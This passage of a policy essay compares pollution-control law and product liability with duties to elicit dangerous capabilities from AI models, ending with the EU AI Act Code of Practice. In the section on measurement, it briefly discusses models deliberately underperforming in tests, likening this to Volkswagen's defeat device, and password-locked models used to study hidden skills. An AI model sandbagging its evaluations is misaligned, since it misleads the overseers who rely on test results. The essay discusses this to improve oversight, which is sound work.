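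The revised Article 15(3) requires authorities to set "the strictest achievable emission limit values" for each installation, and the operator has to analyse whether it could meet the strictest end of the range. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, describes this as a duty to consider the entire range and the feasibility of the strictest limit (EEB 2024). For the coal plant, the discussion would start at 65, and an operator that wanted 110 would have to show why it could not do better. An operator with good technical reasons could still end up at 150.

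Similarly, if an elicitation standard accepted anything from 5 million to 50 million tokens per task, many developers would probably use 5 million. The European remedy was to keep the range and make the operator justify any departure from its strict end.

The change is only beginning to take effect. Member states had to put the revision into national law by July 2026, but existing plants follow the old version until their sector gets new conclusions or their permit is updated. More than 130 experts met in February to finalise the first conclusions under the new rules, for ceramics, according to *BREF News* (2026), the news page of the European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions in Seville. Some governments have asked for changes to Article 15(3), but the simplifications in the European Commission's *Environment Omnibus Package* (2026), a presentation to member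 states, do not change it.

### Techniques that cost too much or come too early

The working group already considers cost when it decides which techniques are available. An authority can consider cost again for an individual plant, and allow emissions above the range if the cost of meeting the range would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The disproportion must result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics, so financial trouble alone does not qualify. The authority must record its reasons in an annex to the permit.

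The 2024 revision tightened this exception. Authorities may not grant it where it could put a legal quality standard at risk, and the Commission must produce a standard method for comparing costs with benefits. Such a comparison would be difficult for elicitation, because a developer asking to skip an expensive test would have to estimate, without running it, how likely it was to reveal something dangerous.

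The law has a separate category, "emerging techniques", for novel techniques that are not yet available but that, if commercially developed, could protect people and the environment better than existing BAT, or equally well at lower cost. Under the guidance, experts should include only those with a good chance of becoming BAT soon, and should estimate their performance, their cost and when they might be ready. A listing gives operators notice that they may have to adopt the technique later, but does not itself oblige them to.

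The law also encourages operators to try emerging techniques. Under the 2010 directive, an authority could suspend the usual limits for up to nine months while a plant tested one, and the revision extends this to 30 months. An authority may give a plant six years instead of the usual four to meet new conclusions if the plant will then match the emissions expected from an emerging technique. In July 2026 a committee of member states approved new guidance that gives emerging techniques more weight in drafting BAT conclusions. Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a Norwegian page tracking the change, still listed the guidance as a draft in October.

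Many elicitation methods are at this stage. A researcher may have published a scaffold and shown that it helps one model, but few people have tried it on others. An official list of emerging methods would give developers notice of them without requiring developers to use every newly published method. It could also name promising combinations of existing techniques, which would reduce later arguments about whether an untried combination counted as a method of the time.

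### Three American tests

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national pollution limits for whole industries, using different legal tests for different kinds of pollution.

The Clean Water Act requires existing factories that discharge toxic pollutants into rivers and lakes to meet limits reflecting the "best available technology economically achievable". The EPA studies an industry, selects a technology and calculates what a plant using it well would discharge. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1989), a federal appeals court held that Congress meant these limits to be based on the single best-performing plant in an industry. The EPA has to consider cost, mainly by asking whether the industry can afford the technology, but it need not show that the benefits exceed the cost.

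A regulator can't satisfy this test just by choosing the customary technique. In *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA* (2019), the same court struck down the EPA's choice of settling ponds for two kinds of wastewater from power stations. The agency had relied on such ponds since 1982, and its own evidence showed that they removed dissolved metals poorly.

For hazardous air pollutants such as mercury, the Clean Air Act bases the minimum standard on what the best-performing plants already achieve. In a category with at least 30 existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which the EPA has data. In smaller categories, the EPA uses the best five. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA can't consider cost when setting this minimum, or "floor", but does consider it when deciding whether to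 set a stricter limit.

Suppose an industry has 50 plants, and the best six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units of a pollutant. Their average is 4, so even two of these six would have to improve, before any allowance for normal variation. The EPA once tried an easier approach. It identified the technology that the leaders used and set the floor at the worst result of any plant using it. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), a federal appeals court rejected this because the floor has to reflect what the best plants actually achieve. Two plants can get very different results from the same equipment, just as two teams can get different results from the same scaffold.

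The president can exempt a plant for up to two years if the technology to comply is not available and an exemption serves national security. In April 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from tighter limits on toxic metals. The EPA had found a year earlier that most coal plants could already meet the main new limit. So "available" can mean quite different things depending on who decides.

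For new plants and common pollutants, the Clean Air Act uses a more forward-looking test. Emission limits must reflect the best system of emission reduction that the EPA finds "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Cement makers challenged an early set of these limits in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), arguing that the EPA had not shown that new plants could meet them. The court held that the test is "what may fairly be projected for the regulated future", because the limits apply to plants not yet built. The EPA could project from existing technology if the projection was reasonable, but could not rely on a "crystal ball".

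The court nevertheless sent the cement limits back to the EPA, because the agency had released details of its tests too late for the cement makers to criticise them properly and had not answered the criticisms they did make. A regulator that based an elicitation standard on developers' confidential results could face the same objection.

Later cases show how far the EPA may rely on projection. In *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999), the court let the EPA set nitrogen oxide limits for industrial boilers by extrapolating from how catalysts performed at power stations. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not base limits for existing coal plants on moving electricity production to cleaner sources.

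Projection also gives the regulator a lot of discretion. In 2024 the EPA decided that capturing 90% of a coal plant's carbon dioxide was adequately demonstrated, and it based its limits for long-running plants on that finding. The technology had hardly changed by June 2025, when the EPA, under a new administration, proposed to repeal those limits, arguing among other things that capture at that level was not adequately demonstrated.

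### Which design would suit elicitation

The European and American rules differ on whose performance sets the standard, how well proven a technique must be, and how much allowance they make for cost.

| Rule | Whose performance counts | How proven the technique must be | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU best available techniques | A range, from the best plant to the spread of plants using BAT | Ready for use in the sector | Affects the choice of techniques and exceptions for individual plants |
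| Clean Water Act, toxic pollutants | The best-performing plant | Available, even if few plants use it | The industry must be able to afford it |
| Clean Air Act, floor for existing plants | The average of the best 12%, or of the best five in small categories | Already achieved in practice | None |
| Clean Air Act, new plants | The best adequately demonstrated system | The EPA may project from existing technology | Must be reasonable |

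An average of leading performers makes sense for an industry with hundreds of plants. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so the average of the best five could be close to the average of the whole industry. If all of these companies tested too little, the standard would be too low, which is the problem Judge Hand identified in the tugboat case. The Clean Water Act's focus on the best performer would suit such a small industry better.

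In a field with so many private methods, that approach might discourage developers from disclosing better techniques, because doing so would raise the standard for themselves as well as their competitors. Factory owners have the same incentive, but a regulator can measure a clean plant's emissions even if its owner won't explain how the plant achieves them.

A rule can cover more of the method gap if it accepts projected methods as well as proven ones. A regulator that accepts only proven methods leaves out a scaffold that has worked on one model but not yet on the model under test. Under the reasoning in *Lignite Energy Council*, the regulator could require that scaffold if there was good reason to expect the results to carry over. But projection can't cover methods that nobody has thought of, because it only applies to techniques that people can already describe.

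Ignoring cost is easier to defend when the standard comes from what companies already do. If several plants have met a floor and stayed in business, nobody can say it is unaffordable for the whole industry. Similarly, if a developer routinely spends 50 million tokens per task on its own tests, a rival of similar size would struggle to argue that doing the same is too expensive. That argument would be more reasonable against a budget no developer had ever used.

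### Nothing to measure at the stack

These rules usually prescribe a result and let the operator choose the method. This works because an inspector can measure pollution without knowing which technique the plant used.

At a power station, engineers can measure the gas on both sides of the catalyst. If 600 milligrams of nitrogen oxides go in and 60 come out, the catalyst has removed 90%. Elicitation has no such independent measurement, and this is the main weakness of the analogy. The only evidence of what a model can do comes from the methods whose quality is in question. If a model solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks, the score alone doesn't show whether the model is weak or the testers examined it badly. Nobody can work out what percentage of the model's attainable capability the test has brought out, because the total is unknown.

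Developers also face the opposite incentive from power stations. Neglecting a catalyst raises a station's emissions reading and may put it over its limit, but neglecting elicitation lowers a model's capability score and makes the model look safer. A rule based only on the score would therefore reward a developer for doing less elicitation.

Measurement can fail in pollution control too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions during the test. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, where they found far more pollution than in the laboratory. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests poses a similar problem, but testers have no comparable instrument for measuring its capabilities. They can observe the model in ordinary use, but users may never ask it to do the dangerous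 task, or it may fail for lack of a better scaffold.

Regulators could still compare elicitation methods with each other. If two teams test the same model under the same conditions, and one gets it to solve 60 tasks while the other gets it to solve 45, the first team's method is better for that model and those tasks. Models with public weights would suit such comparisons because any laboratory can run them. Researchers could also train a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then check whether testers can find the skill without it. The model's performance with the password would give them a known total to measure against, though a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to bring out than one nobody knows about.

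American law has a precedent for regulating pollution that nobody can practically measure. Demolishing a building that contains asbestos releases fibres into the open air instead of through a chimney where they could be measured, so the EPA told demolition contractors to wet the asbestos before removing it. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this instruction was not an "emission standard", the kind of rule the law then allowed the EPA to enforce through criminal prosecution. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in the same period so that the EPA could prescribe equipment or working methods where a numerical limit was not feasible. An operator may use a different method if it shows that the alternative would reduce emissions at least as much.

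An elicitation duty would probably have to resemble the asbestos rule more than the limits on power stations. Developers would have to use specified methods and put a specified amount of effort into them, and an inspector would check the test records. A developer could substitute its own method after showing that it performed at least as well as the listed ones on several models. But the quality of the list would matter much more than it does for power stations, where a poor choice of technique shows up in the readings. If the listed methods were poor, every developer could comply, and nobody would notice the problem until someone tried a better method on the same models.

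## When methods improve after the decision

Eventually someone tries a better method, but by then the plant has its permit, the customer has the product, or the developer has released the model based on an older test. Regulators mostly handle this through scheduled reviews, while courts have developed duties that continue after a sale.

### The European review cycle

A European coal plant keeps its old emission limits until experts have revised the BAT reference document for its sector, the European Commission has adopted new conclusions, and the local authority has reconsidered the plant's permit.

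Under recital 13 of the 2010 directive on industrial emissions, the Commission should aim to update each reference document within eight years of the previous version. Article 21(3) gives authorities four years from the publication of new conclusions to reconsider the permits of existing plants, change them if necessary and make sure the plants comply. New plants must comply from the start.

In practice the work can take longer. Experts did not meet to begin revising the 2006 reference document for large combustion plants until October 2011.

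| Stage for large combustion plants | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the kick-off meeting to the experts' final meeting | October 2011 to June 2015 | 3 years 8 months |
| Opinion, vote, adoption and publication | June 2015 to August 2017 | 2 years 2 months |
| Reconsidering permits and bringing plants into line | August 2017 to August 2021 | 4 years |
| Total | October 2011 to August 2021 | 9 years 10 months |

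Some techniques take even longer to reach plants because they become ready just after the experts stop accepting evidence. Suppose reviews take place every eight years, publication comes two years after the cut-off for evidence, and plants then have four years to comply. A technique that just meets the cut-off reaches every plant within six years, but one that just misses it can take 14, because the next cut-off is eight years away.

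When the European Parliament and Council revised the directive in 2024, they acknowledged the experts' growing workload and asked the Commission to commit adequate resources. Those resources could shorten the review, but not the four years that plants are given to design, order and install equipment. An elicitation rule would not need to allow that long, since a developer can retest a model without building anything.

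The 2010 directive also requires an authority to reconsider a permit early if the plant's pollution is serious enough to require new limits, or if safe operation requires other techniques. Where no BAT conclusions cover a plant, the authority must reconsider the permit once better techniques allow a significant cut in emissions.

### How lighter rules keep old plants open

European law gives existing plants extra time, but American law has often exempted them. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal limits on several common pollutants for new plants but left existing ones out, a practice known as grandfathering. *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, The Regulatory Review, 2016) names coal-fired power stations as the most notable case. States could still regulate these plants but did so unevenly.

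The exemption would have mattered less if the old plants had soon closed. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins (2005) explains why such an exemption tends to keep them open. In his model, a competitive firm runs a machine until its rising maintenance costs equal the net revenue it brings in. A rule that makes new machines more expensive delays that point.

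Suppose an old power plant earns $30 million a year before maintenance. Maintenance costs nothing at first and rises by $1 million each year, so the owner plans to close the plant when it is 30 years old. Then a law requires expensive pollution controls on new plants only. Investors will not build any until electricity prices rise enough to pay for the controls, and the old plant gets the higher price too. If that raises its earnings before maintenance to $35 million a year, the owner will run it until it is 35.

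The delay can increase pollution for a while. Suppose the old plant emits 10 units a year, and its replacement would emit 4 without the new law and 2 with it. If the law keeps the old plant running for five more years, that adds 30 units, and the cleaner replacement then needs 15 years to make up for them. Stavins accepts that stricter rules for new sources should eventually reduce emissions, but notes that the "short term" is very long for something as durable as a power station.

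The studies he surveys confirm that such rules delay the replacement of old equipment and raise the total cost of controlling pollution, but only some also find that environmental progress slowed. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) examines New Source Review, the programme that requires new boilers, but not existing ones, to have costly sulphur dioxide controls. It finds that this difference in treatment made exempt coal boilers less likely to retire. That need not mean more pollution overall, because investors put off by the rules for new coal plants may build cleaner gas plants instead.

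There are decent reasons for treating old plants more gently. Building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, and changing the rules after someone has invested can seem unfair. Stavins adds a political explanation, which is that existing companies benefit from rules that burden newcomers, and politicians prefer to put the costs on plants that don't exist yet.

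The cost argument is weak for elicitation, because testing an old model with a new scaffold costs about as much as testing a new model with it. The political argument applies quite well. If only new models needed the latest tests, established developers could keep selling their old ones while newcomers paid for more testing. The effect on retirement would probably be smaller than for power stations, though, since better models quickly make old ones obsolete.

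Developers might also be tempted to present a new model as an old one. An old power station loses its exemption if its owner makes a major modification that increases emissions, and American utilities have spent decades arguing with the EPA over which overhauls count as routine maintenance. A developer could similarly describe a much more capable model as an update. A rule that treated old and new models differently would therefore need a test for when an update creates a new model, preferably based on what the model can do rather than on its name.

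### Settling ponds from 1982

The Clean Water Act requires the EPA to review its limits for toxic pollutants at least every five years and revise them if appropriate. Yet the agency left its national limits for wastewater from steam power stations unchanged from 1982 to 2015, so a legal duty to review a standard regularly is evidently not enough to keep it current.

The 1982 limits relied on settling ponds, where solid particles sink to the bottom. In 2015 the EPA chose newer technologies for most of the industry's wastewater but kept the ponds as the "best available technology" for two kinds. One was leachate, the liquid that seeps through landfills and ponds full of coal ash. The other was "legacy" wastewater, which a plant had produced before the stricter limits applied to it. Similar wastewater from the same plant could therefore face different limits depending on when the plant produced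 it.

The Fifth Circuit's *Southwestern Electric Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), the appeal ruling mentioned in the previous section, overturned both choices. The EPA had admitted that the ponds worked poorly and had found that affordable alternatives were widely available. It argued that it lacked data on how the newer treatments would work on legacy wastewater, which often contains a mix of several kinds of waste. But it admitted that several plants were already treating mixed wastewater with chemicals.

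The EPA defended its choice for leachate partly by arguing that it made up a very small share of the industry's pollution. The judges noted that leachate alone would be the country's 18th-largest source of water pollution. According to Justia's summary of *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA* (2019), the court held that the agency had conflated the "best available" standard with the weaker "best practicable" one. Congress had meant the weaker standard as a first step, so the EPA could not use the same ponds to satisfy both.

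This reasoning would help challenge an outdated list of elicitation methods. Suppose a regulator admits that asking a model each question once misses many dangerous abilities, and that several developers already use something better. The regulator could not then call asking once the best method just because nobody has tried the alternatives on every type of model. However, the court did not decide whether the EPA may ever set an easier limit for waste because it is older, so the ruling doesn't establish that old models must meet the same standard as new ones.

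No plant got new equipment as a direct result of the court's decision. Until the EPA replaces national limits that a court has struck down, permit writers must set limits case by case. The agency issued replacements in May 2024. They prohibited any discharge of the leachate that plants collect, and limited the mercury and arsenic in leachate that escapes into groundwater and in some legacy wastewater.

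The next administration began to loosen these requirements. In December 2025 it gave plants another five years, until 31 December 2034, to stop discharging collected leachate and two other kinds of wastewater, according to an EPA fact sheet (2025). One of its reasons was rising demand for electricity, including from AI data centres. Environmental groups have challenged the extension in court.

The EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2026), a proposal published in May, would also change the rules for leachate that escapes into groundwater. Plants that pump it out and discharge it would still face numerical limits, but they too would have until the end of 2034 to comply. The agency knows of seven such plants. Where leachate reaches a river underground, which the agency estimates could be the case at up to 104 plants, permit writers would set limits case by case. The agency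 expects savings of $446 million to $1.09 billion a year. It argues that it has no data on how well the treatment works once leachate has mixed with groundwater.

The EPA does not appear to have finalised this proposal, so the 2024 limits remain the official ones. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, a federal appeals court agreed in February to pause the lawsuits challenging those limits while the agency reconsiders them. If the 2034 deadline holds, the ban on discharging collected leachate will take full effect 52 years after the EPA adopted the settling-pond standard and 15 years after the court rejected that standard.

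### Duties after a sale

Courts usually judge a product by what people knew when the company sold it. Many American states nevertheless require sellers to warn customers about dangers that come to light later. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the summary of American law discussed earlier, makes a seller liable for failing to give such a warning if a reasonable seller would have given it. That depends on four conditions:

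1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

This duty can apply even if the product was not defective when the company sold it, so it could cover an ability that fell within the method gap at release. But under the official comments, most sellers are not expected to look for new dangers, and the duty usually arises because new information has reached them. Drug makers are an exception, since courts have traditionally expected them to keep testing and monitoring their products. The duty to recall is narrower. Under Section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government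 has ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly.

Warnings suit ordinary products better than dangerous AI abilities. A farmer who learns that part of a machine may fall can stand clear of it, but announcing that a model is unexpectedly good at hacking also alerts criminals, who will want to use it. Possible victims, such as hospitals, most need the warning, but the developer usually has no list of them. The developer could still warn government security agencies and the makers of vulnerable software before announcing the discovery publicly.

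German law goes further, requiring manufacturers under its general law on fault to monitor their products after sale. They must follow complaints, accident reports and scientific research, and respond to the dangers they find. In 1986 the Federal Supreme Court applied this duty in the case of a rider killed when a motorcycle became unstable with a fairing made by another company. It held that manufacturers must also watch for dangers that arise when their products are used with other companies' accessories.

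A scaffold is rather like that fairing. Someone other than the developer may write it years after a model's release, and it may make the model dangerous in a way that the model alone was not. By analogy with the motorcycle case, a developer would have to follow published work on the scaffolds people use with its model and find out what those scaffolds do, rather than wait for an accident report. It is uncertain how much testing a German court would require, because testing every accessory takes much more work than reading about them.

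In a 2008 case about electrically adjustable care beds, the same court considered what a manufacturer has to do after discovering a danger. An insurer had paid to make some beds safer and wanted the manufacturer to reimburse it. The court refused because a warning can be enough, and the duty to protect people from danger does not entitle every buyer to a free repair. But it recognised that a manufacturer may have to do more if users are likely to ignore the warning and put other people at risk. Someone who wants to use a model to attack a hospital is a clear example of such a user.

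### Software that the maker still controls

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive this month, a manufacturer can remain in control of a product after selling it. Earlier rules treated the sale as the moment when the manufacturer gave up control, but software companies often keep changing a product after customers have it. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer remains in control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else, or if it authorises another company to supply or modify parts of the product.

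Control affects three parts of a claim:

- When a court decides whether the product was defective, it can consider the safety people were entitled to expect when the product left the manufacturer's control, not only when it first went on sale.
- A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control.
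- The development-risk defence covers knowledge during the period of control as well as knowledge at release.

The third change matters most for elicitation. Suppose a developer releases a model in June 2027 and keeps it on its own servers, where customers use it over the internet. In May 2029 a researcher publishes a scaffold that reveals a dangerous ability in the model. Two months later an attacker uses that scaffold against a hospital, and a patient is hurt. Nobody could have discovered the ability in June 2027, but the developer could have discovered it by the time of the attack.

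The developer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable when it released the product "or during the period" of its control. Its only argument from this wording is that "or" lets it choose the earlier date. This reading would make the added words nearly useless. Knowledge normally accumulates, so a defect that nobody could discover in 2029 was almost certainly undiscoverable in 2027 too, and no producer would need the second option. Recital 52 also mentions only the period of control. A court would therefore probably count the 2029 scaffold. Knowledge that emerged only after the patient's injury should not count, although the directive doesn't say so explicitly.

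The directive does not require developers to retest models or provide updates, but it makes them more likely to pay damages if they don't and someone is hurt. An old model does not become defective merely because its developer has released a better one, so the claimant still has to prove the defect.

If an update changes a product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also increases the risk, the law generally treats the result as a new product. This starts a new ten-year period, after which injured people can usually no longer bring claims. A company that modifies another developer's model this much without the developer's permission, and then supplies the result commercially, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Lawyers can use these criteria as a starting point for distinguishing a real update from a new model under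 an old name.

Published weights fit the control rule less well. The developer can always release a corrected version, so on a literal reading of Article 4(5) it might remain in control indefinitely. But it cannot make anyone replace a copy they already have. Under recital 51, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if supplying or installing it is beyond its control. A court might well use the same reasoning to decide that the developer's control of each copy ended when a user downloaded it. Scaffolds developed after the download would then not count against the developer's development-risk defence.

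The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a university that publishes a model for research could be exempt. The exception probably would not protect a company that gives weights away to attract paying customers, because the directive can apply to products that businesses supply free of charge. Even a commercial developer is generally safe from new claims after ten years, though its published weights may still work and methods for using them may have improved a great deal by then.

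### Calendar, trigger or continuing duty

These precedents offer three ways to update a test result. A regulator can require a new test on fixed dates, require one when a better method appears, or hold the developer responsible for keeping up with new methods while it controls the model.

Suppose a researcher publishes a much better scaffold on 10 January. A developer that retests its model every 1 July would rely on an outdated result for nearly six months. A rule requiring a new test within 30 days of a significant discovery would set a deadline of 9 February. A continuing duty would set no fixed deadline, and the developer might learn when it should have acted only after someone had been hurt and a court had looked back at the evidence.

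The 30-day rule is the fastest, but somebody has to decide which discoveries are significant. Developers have a reason to overlook them, because each one means more work and perhaps bad news about a profitable model. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a numerical trigger, such as a published method that enables a comparable model to solve at least 10 more tasks out of 100. That trigger would still miss gradual progress, since five methods that each added three tasks might together add 15 without any of them meeting it.

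Reviews on fixed dates catch this kind of accumulation even if no one notices a particular paper. But as the history of the settling ponds shows, officials can review a standard without changing it, or postpone the date when a change takes effect. A continuing duty applies at all times and is harder to postpone, but it is too vague for a testing team to know what to do day to day.

For a model that the developer hosts on its own servers, these methods work best together. A trigger would cover major discoveries, a fixed date would cover small ones, and liability would discourage the developer from ignoring either. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers also combines dates and triggers. Repeated testing need not be very expensive. At the average of $10 per attempt in AISI's earlier hacking tests, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000, not counting staff time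 or the work of adapting a new scaffold.

A new result is valuable for a hosted model because the developer can respond by adding safeguards, restricting the dangerous function to customers it has checked, or withdrawing the model. A withdrawn model no longer needs retesting unless someone else has a copy, such as a thief who stole the weights.

Retesting a model cannot bring back copies of its published weights. The important decision is therefore whether to publish them, and in making it, the developer has to allow for the scaffolds and training methods that other people will develop later. If a court or regulator considered only the methods available on publication day, the method gap would stay open for as long as anyone kept a copy.

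A narrower duty would still make sense after a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer could follow new research, test major discoveries on its model and warn the people best able to defend against them, much as the German and American rules on products suggest. Retesting on fixed dates would be less useful because the developer could often do little with the result, although a bad result might persuade it not to publish the weights of its next model.

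## What European AI rules already require

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risks that come with capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

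Article 55 doesn't state a reference date, but it tells developers to perform evaluations, so the natural reading is that they must use the state of the art at the time they evaluate. The word "standardised" complicates this reading, because the newest scaffold is unlikely to be in any standard. For now, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Once a harmonised European standard exists, developers that follow it will be presumed to comply. A developer that doesn't follow either one must convince the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

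Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act.

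### Best practice, state of the art and beyond

The Code's glossary distinguishes three levels of method. Best practice consists of the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best "at any given point in time". The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "More innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art. A measure from any level can be "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

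Only the definition of best practice mentions time, but the forefront of research moves too, so what each standard requires depends on the date. Suppose most developers run hacking tests with 5 million tokens per task, while two research groups have shown that 50 million reveals much more capability. Best practice would be 5 million and the state of the art would be 50 million. A rule that requires the state of the art therefore applies even when a whole industry has fallen behind, as the tug owners had in *The T.J. Hooper*.

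The Code's definition of the state of the art is closer to product liability's "most advanced" knowledge than to environmental law's best available techniques, because it does not require a method to be mature, affordable or accessible. Other parts of the Code soften this somewhat by calling for effort proportionate to the risk and allowing small companies to comply in simpler ways. But a developer could not argue from the definition alone that a method was too new or too expensive.

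Under recital (a), appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. This exception is sensible for a model that is plainly too weak to be dangerous. For a capable model it is close to circular, because the developer would need thorough elicitation to show that the exception applies.

### How hard a developer has to try

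Appendix 3.2 requires developers to evaluate their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers. Examples include more computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

The appendix also sets two minimum levels. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the "misuse actors" in the risk scenario under examination. The test must also match the way people are expected to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools in products that the developer plans to build with it. A developer has to meet all of these requirements, so the most demanding one sets the standard. For example, the developer has to match criminals who use a scaffold that researchers have ignored, and it has to keep up with researchers even if criminals are behind them.

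This combines a standard based on the methods of the day with the main alternative, judging elicitation by what an attacker would do. Developers choose which attacker to consider, because they write the risk scenarios themselves. The Code precisely describes one attacker, but only for protecting models against theft: a group equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. At the average of $10 per attempt in AISI's earlier hacking tests, €1 million would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts. A developer that used this group as its misuse actor would need a much larger testing budget than one that imagined a lone amateur.

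The Code also does not specify whether developers should match only today's attackers or also those who may appear later in the model's working life. Its definition of elicitation suggests the longer period, because the aim is to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". But developers can only use techniques that exist, so the safety margin has to provide most of the allowance for future attackers.

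Appendix 3.4 covers the resources behind the test. Evaluation teams must have:

- enough access to the model, where appropriate including a version with the fewest safeguards
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests
- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- enough staff and engineering support, including to find software bugs and refusals that lower a model's score

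The only number in this list is "at least 20 business days", or about four weeks, which the Code gives as an example of an appropriate length of time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. It is a useful check on a developer that gives its testers only a weekend before a launch, but it is a poor measure of effort. In four weeks, the testing could be done by one person or a team of 20, and a test could use 2.5 million tokens or 50 million. The Code leaves developers to decide what computing budget is "adequate".

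Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, with adequate time, access and resources. A developer can go without them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already qualified as safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. If it found none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### When a developer has to look again

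Before releasing a model, a developer must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. If the developer is acting in good faith and provides an interim report, the AI Office may let it send the full one up to 15 business days late. Measure 7.6 covers updates to the report, and Measure 1.3 covers updates to the developer's general safety policy, which the Code calls a framework.

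| What happens | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk | Reassess the risk and update the Model Report | A reasonable time after it becomes aware |
| The developer undermines that case by deliberately changing the model | Reassess the risk and update the Model Report | Before it releases the change |
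| Six months pass, for the developer's most capable models | Send an updated Model Report | Every six months, with exceptions |
| A year passes, or the developer has reason to doubt its framework sooner | Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company is following it | Whichever comes first |

The Code lists developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" among its examples of grounds for an update. A developer may therefore have to reassess a model because of a new scaffold, even if the model has not changed since its release. But an advance triggers an update only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that it undermines the case for that particular model. If a better scaffold raises scores on hacking tasks from 30 to 33 and the dangerous level is 80, the old case probably still holds.

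The update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. While a model is on the market, the developer must also gather information about its capabilities, so it can't safely wait for someone else to tell it about a new method. Suggested ways to gather this information include public leaderboards, bug bounties and support for outside research. German manufacturers have a similar duty to follow research on their products and accessories.

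The six-month update looks like the fixed-date review that would catch a series of small advances. But a developer does not have to send one in three situations:

1. The model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report.
2. The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every identified risk.

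The unchanged-model exception could be a serious gap. Suppose a developer does not change its model for six months, but several small advances, none enough to trigger an update on its own, raise the scores that testers can get from it. The developer owes no six-month report if "capabilities" means what the model could do all along, but must report if it means what people can get the model to do. The glossary supports the second, broader meaning, since it describes elicitation as work to "enhance" capabilities. Measure 7.6 also lists access to additional tools and increased computing time as examples of changes. The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating that better elicitation counts as a change.

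Even when an update is due, a developer need not repeat the parts of its earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The developer is the first to judge whether last year's elicitation is still appropriate, which is again a judgement about the state of the art.

### A margin for what the tests missed

The Code requires developers to allow for what a state-of-the-art test may miss. Under Measure 4.1, they divide each main risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities and decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. When setting the margin, they must consider possible under-elicitation, the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and improvements in capability after the test.

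None of the liability rules or pollution standards discussed earlier has a direct equivalent of the Code's safety margin. The development-risk defence can free a producer from liability altogether. A developer that follows the Code, by contrast, has to assume before release that its tests missed something, and may have to add safeguards or hold the model back even if its elicitation was excellent. The margin therefore covers some of the gap left by the methods of the day, as well as any shortfall in the developer's effort.

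The Code requires only that the safety margin be "appropriate". It gives no formula or minimum size, although a developer could calculate a margin from past errors. The Model Report must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for acceptable risk would fail. A careful developer could use these conditions to set its own numerical trigger for retesting.

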